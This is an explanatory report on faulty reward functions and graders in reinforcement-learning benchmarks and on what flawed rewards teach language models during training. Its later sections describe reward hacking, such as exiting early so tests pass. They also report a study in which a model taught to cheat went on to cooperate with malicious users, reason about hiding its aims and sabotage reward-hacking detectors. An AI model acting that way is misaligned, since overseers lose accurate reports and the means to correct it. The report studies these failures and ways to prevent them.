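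A 1.7-point lead does not establish that Soft Modularization is better. Jordan and colleagues tested how many seeds are needed to rank algorithms reliably. They used eight standard algorithms on 14 classic environments and treated about 334,000 runs of each algorithm-environment pair as the ground truth. Weighting every environment equally, they concluded that the usual 95% confidence intervals could not be trusted with fewer than 100 seeds. That number doesn't transfer directly to Meta-World, which is a different benchmark, but ten seeds are few for ranking two algorithms with such close scores.

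The result for fifty tasks is less certain because McLean and colleagues give two V2 scores for MOORE, 65.3 in their main comparison and 72.0 in an appendix. At 65.3, MOORE is level with Soft Modularization, as their text also says, but at 72.0 it is 6.2 points ahead.

The paper attributes the higher V2 scores to smaller differences in reward scale, which make it easier for the network to predict future rewards. As evidence, it reports that one algorithm had a much lower prediction loss and a higher success rate on V2. The loss comparison is weak evidence, because dividing every reward by 120 would reduce a squared error by a factor of 14,400 even if the predictions were no more accurate. V2 also changed which behaviour earns reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scale from that of better-designed rewards. Training on V1 rewards rescaled to the V2 range would have tested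 the effect of scale more directly.

### The score that the MOORE paper used

In their caption, McLean and colleagues attribute the published scores to the MOORE paper, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* by Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo (2023). But that paper compares MOORE's 88.7 with 63.0 for Soft Modularization, and it has no fifty-task score for Soft Modularization.

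Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced the algorithm in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* and reported the scores of 71.8 and 61.0 there. They trained it on the older tasks with three seeds. Comparing 88.7 with 71.8 therefore mixes results from two reward functions, but that isn't the comparison Hendawy and colleagues published.

The 63.0 and the other MT10 baselines had been copied from *PaCo* (2022). Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who wrote that paper, knew about the version problem. In a footnote, they say they adapted the rival algorithms and ran them on the second version of Meta-World because earlier papers had used the first version, fixed goals or both.

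Soft Modularization scored 63.0 in Sun and colleagues' experiment and 84.9 in the other study. If Sun and colleagues used the V2 rewards for every algorithm, as McLean and colleagues' account of PaCo implies, a difference in rewards cannot explain this gap. The gap of 21.9 points is also larger than the 13.5 points that McLean and colleagues gained by changing the reward. The cause is probably the implementation or the training settings. Sun and colleagues may have stopped training Soft Modularization before it finished learning, because its score was still rising, from 56.6 after 15 million steps to 63.0 after 20 million.

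A low score for a rival algorithm can therefore spread the same way as a score from an outdated reward. Sun and colleagues ran Soft Modularization once for their own comparison, and Hendawy and colleagues reused the result. A reader who checked only that both papers used V2 would have found nothing wrong.

### Gaps that the reward does not explain

PaCo's published score also depends on a detail of its training. When the prediction loss on one task grows past a threshold, PaCo leaves that task out of the update. It then replaces the task's mixing weights with a random blend of the weights from tasks that are still training normally. Sun and colleagues tested these steps over ten seeds:

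| PaCo on MT10 | Average success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 85.4 | 4.5 |
| Leaving out the task only | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| Neither step | 71.6 | 25.7 |

McLean and colleagues' score of 73.6 is close to PaCo's result without either stabilising step. Their appendix gives 71.6 as PaCo's published score, although their main table gives 85.4. They don't say that they left out the stabilising steps, but doing so would explain most of the gap. It might also help explain why PaCo scored only 26.2 on V1, where larger rewards could make the loss more likely to grow out of control. Another possible reason for the low V1 score is that they took PaCo's settings from a paper that had used V2.

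MOORE's score fell from 88.7 to 83.2 in the rerun, although both experiments used V2. Hendawy and colleagues reported an ordinary mean instead of an interquartile mean, and their ten runs had a standard deviation of 5.6. The different averaging method and the variation between runs could explain some of the gap, but an average of ten runs should vary less than a single run.

The largest mismatch is for PCGrad, a method that changes training updates when two tasks pull the network in opposite directions. Its published scores are 90 on ten tasks and 70 on fifty, but McLean and colleagues got 70.5 and 45.8 on V1. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. If so, nobody can now check the published scores.

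Fixed goals could also have contributed to such differences. In the original multi-task setting, the target position in each task never changed, while Yang and colleagues also trained with varying targets. Their standard baseline, a network with a separate output for each task, scored 85.0% on ten tasks with fixed goals and 67.4% with varying ones. This 17.6-point drop is larger than the effect of the reward change on Soft Modularization. Meta-World scores are therefore comparable only if the goals, training length and reward all match.

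McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run their own baselines instead of copying scores. This is good advice, but following it takes a lot of computing time. One of their MT50 experiments took about 25 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. If that is the time for a single seed, ten seeds take 250 hours, and a table with five baselines takes 1,250 hours, or 52 days on one GPU. A rerun also does not guarantee a fair baseline, since Sun and colleagues got the 63.0 for Soft Modularization by running it themselves. It helps to check first that the new implementation can reproduce the original score on the original reward, as McLean and colleagues did with 71.4 against 71.8.

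### Old rewards in copied environments

Developers often copy a benchmark into another library to make it faster or add features. If the original maintainers later fix the reward, the copy keeps the faulty reward until someone updates it.

MO-Gymnasium adapts standard environments for agents with several objectives. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Ant* describes a version of Ant that returns separate rewards for speed in two directions and for control cost. Before version 5, this environment left contact forces out of the reward and observation, as Ant-v4 did.

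The library adds the survival bonus and contact cost to every objective. A user who combines the objectives with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ therefore gets

w₁ × forward speed + w₂ × sideways speed − w₃ × control cost + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × (survival bonus − contact cost)

Weights of 1, 0 and 1 count the bonus and contact cost twice, although they might appear to give the original Ant reward. The documentation gives a correct way to recover that reward, which is to merge the control cost into the speed objectives and use weights of 1 and 0. However, its example is presented as recovering Ant-v5 but loads mo-ant-v4, which had no contact cost according to the version history on the same page. The example would therefore reproduce the default reward of Ant-v4.

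The MushroomRL library's Ant also leaves contact forces off by default, as version 4 does. Switching them on does not restore the original penalty, because the code measures only the force between the robot's torso and the floor, whereas Gymnasium uses readings from every body part. An Ant that walks normally on its feet would receive no contact penalty, however hard it landed. The code still describes the environment as the Ant task from a 2015 paper, as implemented in Gymnasium.

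EnvPool, a library that runs many environments quickly in parallel, keeps old names such as Ant-v3 as aliases for newer code. Its Ant-v3 returns the historical 111 observation values, including contact forces, but runs on MuJoCo 3.6.0. Gym's Ant-v3 returned zeros for those forces with MuJoCo 2.0. Users can turn off EnvPool's post_constraint setting to match the older observations. Two papers could therefore both report results on Ant-v3 with a recent simulator even though their agents received different information.

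An alias can also bypass a safeguard. Gymnasium blocks Pusher-v4 on MuJoCo 3, but EnvPool still offers it on MuJoCo 3.6.0 for compatibility, so researchers can still get scores under that name. EnvPool's automated test cannot compare the two versions there because Gymnasium's won't run. When the original is available, the test checks only the format of the observations and actions, according to the documentation.

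### Rewards stored in datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded runs instead of acting in the environment. Datasets such as D4RL store each step as an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation, and mark where episodes end. Fixing the environment's code doesn't change the rewards already stored in a dataset.

Whether a recorded dataset can be repaired depends on the fault. The undeserved survival bonus is easy to remove if the dataset marks falls, because it added exactly 1 point to the last step of each Ant episode that ended in a fall. A time limit recorded as a termination can also be corrected if the episodes are complete and in order, because an episode that ends with the robot still healthy after 1,000 steps was truncated.

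The missing contact cost is harder to restore. If the recording contains zeros instead of contact forces, researchers cannot calculate the penalty from the stored observations and would have to reconstruct each state in the simulator to recalculate the forces. Even after they corrected the reward, the recorded actions might still be those of an agent that learned without the penalty.

Repairing an environment can also create a mismatch with data recorded before the repair. Suppose an agent learns from Ant recordings in which all 84 contact readings are zero, and a researcher then tests it in a simulator that reports real forces. The agent gets inputs that were absent from its training data, so its score may fall even if it had learned to walk well. To avoid this, the dataset would have to specify the simulator version as well as the environment name, and the researcher would have to test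 with the same combination.

### When a shared fault leaves a comparison fair

tarod13 argued that methods tested under the same simulator remain comparable despite the zero contact forces. This argument is strongest when the fault changes every score by a similar amount. For Ant, the missing penalty is between 0 and 39 points over a full episode. If two agents complete their episodes and their scores differ by more than 39 points, subtracting the penalty from those same episodes cannot change which agent scores higher.

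That limit applies only to agents that have already finished training. With a different reward, the agents might have learned different behaviour, and some algorithms may be more sensitive to the change than others. In the Meta-World reruns on ten tasks, when all three methods used the same reward, Soft Modularization came first, MOORE second and PaCo third, whether that reward was V1 or V2. But Soft Modularization's lead over PaCo was 45.2 points on V1 and 11.3 on V2.

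McLean and colleagues also compared two meta-learning methods, MAML and RL², and the result depended on which reward they used. In meta-learning, an agent trains on some tasks and then has to adapt quickly to new ones. MAML learns network weights that a few training updates can adapt to a new task. RL² gives the network its past observations, actions and rewards as inputs, so it can adapt without further updates. With the V2 reward, the two methods had statistically indistinguishable results. With V1, RL² did much worse, while MAML was unaffected.

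McLean and colleagues think RL² performed worse because its network received the raw V1 rewards as inputs, and these could be very large. A paper that tested both methods on V1 would have compared them fairly on that version of the benchmark. Its readers might still have drawn the wrong conclusion about RL² in general, since rescaling the inputs could have removed much of the difference.

The comparability argument therefore supports a claim such as "MAML scored higher than RL² on V1". It gives less support to the claim that MAML is the better method, and none to a comparison between a V1 score and a V2 score. McLean and colleagues say that comparisons between versions are common for multi-task algorithms, but they do not count the papers affected. Jordan and colleagues' 91% figure shows how heavily the field relies on benchmark scores, not how many papers contain a faulty comparison.

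### Ways to correct a released benchmark

The common ways of correcting a fault treat old scores differently:

| Correction | Example | What happens to old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new version and keep the old one | Ant-v5 alongside Ant-v4 | Researchers can reproduce them under the old name |
| Offer both rewards as a setting | Meta-World+ | Researchers can reproduce them if the paper names the reward |
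| Fix the code under the same name | ALE/ChopperCommand-v5 | Researchers need the old software release |
| Select a verified subset of tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Researchers can recalculate them from results for each task |
| Withdraw the benchmark | OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores | They remain in print, with few new scores to compare |

McLean and colleagues restored V1 and kept V2 instead of designing a third reward. They argue that explicit versions would probably have prevented the confusion. Ant's history suggests that a version number is not enough by itself, because Ant-v2 kept its name when a new simulator set its contact cost to zero. The new Meta-World task names, such as reach-v3, could cause a similar problem. Users still choose between the V1 and V2 rewards, so a paper that gives only the task name does not specify which reward was used.

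The work needed to update old scores depends on where the fault was. If a coding benchmark's tests were too weak, researchers can run better tests on the patches they already have, as Yu and colleagues did in the SWE-ABS study. Removing faulty tasks takes even less work, because the new score is just the average over the remaining tasks. If agents were trained on a faulty reward, researchers have to train them again. Many published agents will never be retrained, so it is especially important to keep old reward functions available.

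Fixing the code in place means new users don't have to choose a version, but it can make old scores impossible to check. PCGrad's published results on Meta-World are an extreme case, because the code that probably produced them is gone. An author can still publish an erratum for a paper, as happened with C51's Atari scores, but only if someone notices the problem and can work out the right number.

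Maintainers sometimes undo a change to keep results comparable, even when neither setting is wrong. In September 2021, the Arcade Learning Environment introduced Atari environments with names ending in v5, which by default repeated each action for five frames and let the agent choose from every joystick action. According to the Farama Foundation's release notes, the maintainers went back to four frames and the smaller set of actions that each game uses in February 2022, to match the research published since DQN.

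The change affects how much control an agent has. At 60 frames a second, an agent makes 21,600 choices in 30 minutes of play if each action lasts five frames, and 27,000 if it lasts four. The return to four frames made new v5 scores easier to compare with the older literature, but harder to compare with any v5 scores from the previous five months, because the maintainers kept the same environment names.

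The same project had already changed its default for colour averaging, which blends consecutive frames before the agent sees them. Colour averaging was on by default until version 0.5.0 turned it off in June 2015. Version 0.5.1 turned it back on four months later for backward compatibility, and version 0.6.0 turned it off again in 2017. Neither default was a bug or changed the reward, but an agent trained with one could get a different score with the other. Readers can still interpret a paper's results after such changes if the paper lists its settings and software versions.

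## What faulty rewards teach a model during training

When a benchmark's grader also supplies the training reward, a false pass changes the model as well as a score in the results table. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm makes the answers that passed more likely.

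### Random errors mostly slow learning

Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with f and n again the false-pass and false-fail rates. Then:

expected observed reward = f + (1 − f − n)r

A basic policy-gradient algorithm changes the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward. For a model that answers correctly with probability p, that average is the measured success rate from the start of the report, f + (1 − f − n)p. Subtracting it cancels the constant term f, so a correct answer gets (1 − f − n)(1 − p) on average and a wrong one gets −(1 − f − n)p. With a perfect grader these values would be 1 − p and −p, so the errors only multiply the average update by 1 − f − n.

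With f at 0.2 and n at 0.1, the average update points in the same direction as it would without errors but is 70% of the size, so the model needs about 1.4 times as many steps. If f and n add up to 1, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if they add up to more than 1, it trains the model to give wrong answers. This assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct.

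In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems while randomly flipping the test results, and measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt. Each result is an average of five runs.

| False-pass rate f | False-fail rate n | 1 − f − n | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
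| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The untrained model solved 12.8% of the problems. Training helped whenever f + n was below 1, but almost destroyed the model's ability to solve them when the sum was 1.1. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result. Their runs covered the training problems only twice, which is too short to test whether the final result stays the same.

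### What group normalisation changes

Rad and colleagues used GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. It calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the average removes f, as before, but the errors also affect the standard deviation used as the divisor. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is (1 − f − n)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

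This may explain why false passes did more harm than false fails in the table, although 1 − f − n was 0.3 in both rows. For a question that the model answers correctly 12.8% of the time, with the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, a perfect grader gives an average gap of 2.26 between correct and wrong answers. The false fails reduce this gap to 0.75 and the false passes reduce it to 0.60. Rad and colleagues instead relate the difference in harm to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but their formula for that stage favours the grader with no false fails, which did worse.

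If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If only one of eight answers passes, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whether or not the passing answer is correct.

It also matters whether errors affect single answers or whole groups of answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. When they flipped the results of entire groups, the average late score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 89.0% at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at a 20% rate the average update keeps 60% of its size. Flipping the results of single answers at a 10% rate lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.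 These comparisons rest on two to six runs each, and the confidence intervals include larger losses.

Random errors can also lower the final result. Many developers penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, so training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the reward signal, which moves that balance closer to the start. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives a proof that training with random errors converges to a strictly worse model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) put that paper's measured losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points. They explain the difference from Rad and colleagues' result by the paper's use of a penalty, its fixed training budget and its lack of clipping, a limit on the size of each update.

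### One wrong answer that always passes

Real graders usually make systematic errors. For example, a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the model can learn to write that program.

Suppose a coding grader is correct except that it passes any program that exits before the tests run. At first, the model exits early in 1% of its answers and tries to solve the problem in the other 99%. Only 10% of those attempts are correct, so an attempt earns an average reward of 0.1, while an early exit always earns 1.

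A simple update rule multiplies the probability of each option by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the two probabilities so they add up to 1. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of an early exit by e^0.9, or about 2.46.

| Updates | Early exits | Observed pass rate | Truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 34.3% | 7.3% |
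| 6 | 69.1% | 72.2% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 93.1% | 93.8% | 0.7% |

At the start of training, the grader accepts only 1.1% of wrong answers. If these grading errors were random, the model would learn at 99% of the normal speed. After eight updates, the grader accepts 94% of wrong answers, with no change to its code. A developer who watched only the observed pass rate would think the training was going very well.

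The example holds the success rate of honest attempts at 10%, but real training would also raise that rate. Training favors early exits only when they earn more reward than honest attempts, and it favors them less as the gap narrows. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, early exits would take 46 updates to become the majority, instead of 6. The danger is therefore greatest on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in models that could overwrite their own grader, where overwriting succeeded most readily when honest reward was scarce.

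The model must also produce the trick occasionally, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. A few examples in earlier training can be enough. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the grader. Two of the six began exploiting the grader within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without such examples also learned to exploit the grader, and their real performance stopped improving.

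*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises a model's probability of success above its starting level. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so "success" includes every false pass.

### Plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of this example in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a grader that also passed any answer containing a chosen word.

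The damage from the faulty grader depended on which word it rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report a final success rate of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% when the rewarded word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word before its usual reasoning. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the answers in each group no longer differed in reward and the model stopped improving. With "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output, which led to arithmetic errors.

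Egashira and colleagues used a correct grader to compare the quality of answers containing a trigger phrase with that of the model's other answers. Common phrases led to collapse if the answers containing them were below average, and to a plateau if those answers were above average. Rare phrases that appeared in bad answers mostly disappeared.

The error rate at the start of training poorly predicted the damage. With a grader that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right number, training stalled at a mediocre level. Egashira and colleagues then accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, which halved the range of wrong answers that passed. The results were worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the reward now pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

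Switching to a correct grader once every ten steps largely fixed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required a correct grader on every second step.

The trigger words were artificial, but language-model judges have produced similar failures without anyone planting a flaw. Gupta and Joshi report that when a judge graded mathematics problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly because the model began submitting empty answers, which took over within about 170 steps. WebArena's judge has the same weakness on some tasks. In another experiment, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

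A more accurate judge can help. Plesner and colleagues replaced the MBPP tests with a judge, a model that predicted the tests' results. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% with the real tests. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as in how many.

### Weak tests that did little damage

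When tests repeatedly accept a wrong solution, that solution does not always come to dominate the model's outputs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems with two different rewards, using the same random seeds and number of steps. One reward used MBPP's original tests, about 3 per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

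The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems than the other model. According to the analysis, the loss was probably below 0.75 points. The share of false passes did not grow over 400 training steps, or when training was extended to 800. Results were similar for two other small models.

Part of the inflation came from oddities in the stricter tests. Zhang's audit confirmed that the code was wrong in about 48% of the 2,821 rewarded false passes. Even so, the model was earning a lot of reward for buggy code, and based on the toy example, we would expect it to write more of it.

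The difference is probably that these bugs had nothing in common. Exiting early works on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on the next one, but a mistake that passes the three tests for one MBPP problem doesn't help on another. In the largest group of false passes, Zhang found 55 different wrong programs and no sign of deliberate exploitation, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. The result may not hold for larger models or longer training, which could uncover a trick that works on more problems.

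### False fails and wrong answer keys

False fails withhold reward for correct answers, but they do not create a shortcut. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a grader that rejected every answer written in English, so almost no correct answers passed at first. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

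Rule-based checkers for mathematics produce many false fails because they miss equivalent ways of writing an answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) proposes using a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject, which limits the extra computing. According to the survey, this raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower, but the small model's false-pass rate is unknown.

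An error in the answer key is worse because it causes both kinds of error on the same question. Every correct answer fails, so n is 1 and the multiplier 1 − f − n becomes −f. A correct answer can never earn more reward than a wrong one, and it earns less than the wrong answer in the key.

An earlier, much-discussed experiment suggested that wrong answers in the training data hardly matter, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved greatly when trained on answers that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that dataset and removed 16.4% of it, mainly because those answers were correct. After training on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers, the model scored 9 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than after training on correct ones. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer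 in a box.

The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the right one.

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. They checked 600 of its training questions and found that 372 needed correcting. Across five models, training on the original answers gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

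### Gains from random rewards and low starting scores

A reward decided by a coin toss has f + n = 1, so the derivation predicts no learning. Yet *Spurious Rewards*, the study behind the mislabelled dataset, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse.

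The training algorithm may be part of the explanation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options, and it came to favour whichever one the model already preferred, while the simpler algorithm REINFORCE did not. GRPO could therefore strengthen a useful habit even when the reward did not depend on it. The model may also have seen the benchmark before. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which it received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them, while a Llama model completed 3.8%.

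The starting scores were also too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported a score for the untrained model that was well below its score in official releases or standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated untrained model.

*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500, but the same model scores about 64% in standardised evaluations. Training on random rewards raised the reported score by 21 points, and about 15 of those points only brought it up to the standardised starting score.

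False fails alone could produce such a gap. If a model solves 64% of problems but the grader rejects 23% of its correct answers because of their format, its measured score is 0.64 × 0.77, or about 49%. Training that taught the model only the expected format would raise its score by 15 points, even though it solved no more problems. Chandak and colleagues list answer parsing, sampling settings, length limits and missing examples in the prompt as possible causes.

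Their comparison doesn't prove that the reported gains weren't real. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores as well, but the models needed to check this had not been released. To measure a gain properly, researchers have to run the same corrected evaluation before and after training.

### From exploiting tests to other misconduct

In the examples so far, faulty rewards damaged the skill that the grader was supposed to measure. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model ways to cheat coding tests, either through specially written training documents or through its prompt. One method was to exit early with a code that signals success, as in the toy example. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production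 training that they knew were exploitable.

The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations where it had received no such training. It cooperated with malicious users. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims by appearing to behave well. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training with chat prompts, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

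Three measures reduced the spread of misconduct beyond cheating: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The third cut the other misconduct by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated in nearly every episode. What the model learned apparently depended on whether cheating was against the rules.

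The set-up was artificial because MacDiarmid and colleagues chose environments with known loopholes and taught the model how to use them. In the toy example, this teaching corresponds to raising the starting probability of the trick. The study shows that this kind of spread can happen in realistic coding environments, but not how often ordinary training causes it.

The result may not apply to every faulty grader. Zhang notes that an honest program with an undetected bug involves none of the cheating that seems to drive the spread, though the MBPP experiment did not test for other misconduct.

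In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a related risk in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, that training teaches a model to pursue whatever it believes the grader will reward. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They trained each version on synthetic documents claiming that its grader preferred one behaviour and its users or developers preferred another, then observed which behaviour it followed. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader was said to prefer.

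In the toy example, the model had to find the early exit by chance before training could reinforce it. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval might try an exploit at the first sign of one. The experiment used invented preferences instead of real bugs, so it did not measure how often that would happen.

Developers can penalise cheating when a monitor detects it, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The method also removed some cheating the monitor had not detected, though they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

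Repairing the grader is the more direct remedy. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

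## Tests an author can run on reward code before release

An author can find many of the faults described so far without training an agent, by comparing the code's output with a few numbers worked out by hand. For a reward function like Ant's, the procedure has six steps:

1. Write the intended reward as a formula, including its units, weights and limits and the rule for ending an episode.
2. Check each term alone on hand-made states.
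3. Take many random steps and check that no term is constant.
4. Check that the logged terms add up to the reward.
5. Check the first step of an episode, the last step and a timed-out step.
6. Rerun all of this when a dependency changes.

### The six steps on the Ant reward

Writing out the reward formula can expose a mistake before any code runs. An older version of the Farama Foundation's Ant page gives the forward reward as the position before the action minus the position after it, divided by the time step. It also says the reward is positive when the robot moves forward. But if the robot moves from 0 to 0.3 metres in 0.05 seconds, the formula gives −6. The mistake was presumably only in the documentation, since agents trained on Ant learn to run forward. The current page has the subtraction in the correct order.

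In pseudocode, steps 2 to 5 look like this for Ant:

```
# Step 2: one term at a time
all torques at 0.5              -> control cost is 1
torso moves 0.3 m in 0.05 s     -> forward reward is 6
torso at 0.5 m                  -> survival bonus is 1
torso at 0.1 m                  -> survival bonus is 0
robot standing on the ground    -> contact cost is above 0

# Steps 3 and 4: random actions
repeat 100,000 times:
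    take a random action (start a new episode if one ends)
    check bonus + forward - control - contact = reward
    check logged position = current joint coordinates
    record the four terms
check that each term took at least two different values

# Step 5: beginnings and endings
start an episode, stand still   -> forward reward is near 0
torso falls below 0.2 m         -> terminated, bonus is 0
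stand until the time limit      -> truncated only, bonus is 1
```

The table shows how these checks would have handled the known faults in Ant and related tasks.

| Known fault | Check that catches it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact cost always zero | Standing robot (2), constant terms (3) | Sum of terms (4), because the zeros add up correctly |
| Survival bonus on the step of a fall | Low torso (2), fall (5) | Sum of terms (4), if the log contains the same wrong bonus |
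| Contact cost logged as control cost | Sum of terms (4) | Constant terms (3) |
| Logged position one simulator step late | Joint coordinates (4) | Sum of terms (4) |
| AntMaze goal moved before the reward calculation | Robot placed at the goal (5) | Constant terms (3), because long runs of zeros are normal there |
| Different friction on Walker2d's feet | None | All of them |

To test the contact cost, the author has to put a robot on the ground in the real simulator, because the fault with MuJoCo 2.0 was in the readings the simulator supplied. Passing 30 made-up readings of 1 to the function that calculates the cost would miss this fault, since the function correctly returns 0.015 even with that version. Recalculating the cost from the simulator's own readings would also miss it, since both calculations would give zero.

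A constant value can be correct. In JamesKCS's test on the older simulator, where contact forces worked, 30 of Ant's 84 force readings were always zero. The survival bonus stays at 1 until the robot falls, so the random run has to include some falls to show it changing.

The reward on the first step of an episode can be wrong if data from the previous episode is left over. If a program measured forward speed from the last position it had stored, a robot that ran 100 metres in one episode would get a forward reward of −2,000 on the first step of the next.

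Checks on the reward code all miss Walker2d's uneven feet because the reward correctly follows its formula. An author could find the problem by swapping the positions and torques of the two legs and checking whether the robot moves exactly as before.

Gym already had a test for step 6 that compared two versions of a robot task. According to a copy of the test file hosted by Qodo, it ran both versions for up to 1,000 actions and checked that the observations, rewards and episode endings matched. But both versions ran on the same installed simulator, so with MuJoCo 2.0, Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 would both have returned a contact cost of zero and the test would have passed.

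To catch a change in the simulator, the author has to save results from the old version. Tiny numerical differences can grow over hundreds of steps when a robot is hitting the ground, so comparing single steps works better than comparing long runs. The author can save a few thousand separate states and actions with their reward terms, take one step from each on the new simulator, and compare the new reward terms with the saved ones.

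### What the ready-made checkers cover

Gymnasium's check_env function tests whether an environment follows the Gymnasium interface. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.utils.env_checker* shows that the function checks the format of actions and observations, resets the environment with different random seeds, and tries the display and closing functions. It also resets the environment twice with the same seed, takes the same action each time, and checks that the observation, reward and termination flag match.

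This check does not test whether the reward is correct. A reward function that always returns zero passes, because it gives the same result twice. The check takes at most five steps in the environment and never compares the reward with a formula or with the logged terms. The Farama Foundation sensibly recommends running it after building an environment and whenever the project changes, but doing so does not replace the six steps.

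Stable Baselines3's checker (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker*) goes slightly further. It looks for infinite or undefined numbers over ten random steps. For tasks with a goal, it also has the environment recalculate a reward from the goal and the position reached, and checks that the results agree. AntMaze's robot would be unlikely to reach a goal in so few steps, so the check would probably compare two rewards of zero.

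### Four submissions for a task grader

An author can test a pass-or-fail grader, which has no reward terms to check one by one, by submitting four kinds of work whose correct verdict is already known.

| Submission | Correct verdict | Known fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | MLE-bench's repaired grader, which made one gold medal impossible |
| Do-nothing agent | Fail | tau-bench's airline tasks, 38% of which pass an agent that does nothing |
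| Near-miss | Fail | The Django test that accepts a patch without the text conversion |
| Valid alternative solution | Pass | The pylint test that requires a helper function with a particular name |

The near-miss and the valid alternative take the most work, because someone has to write them for each task. They are also the most informative, since the author usually wrote the grader with the reference solution in mind. For a coding task, a second programmer who has seen only the task description could write the alternative.

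A do-nothing agent will pass some tasks unless the author changes the success criterion. In tau-bench's refusal tasks, for example, the grader could also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it refused the request.

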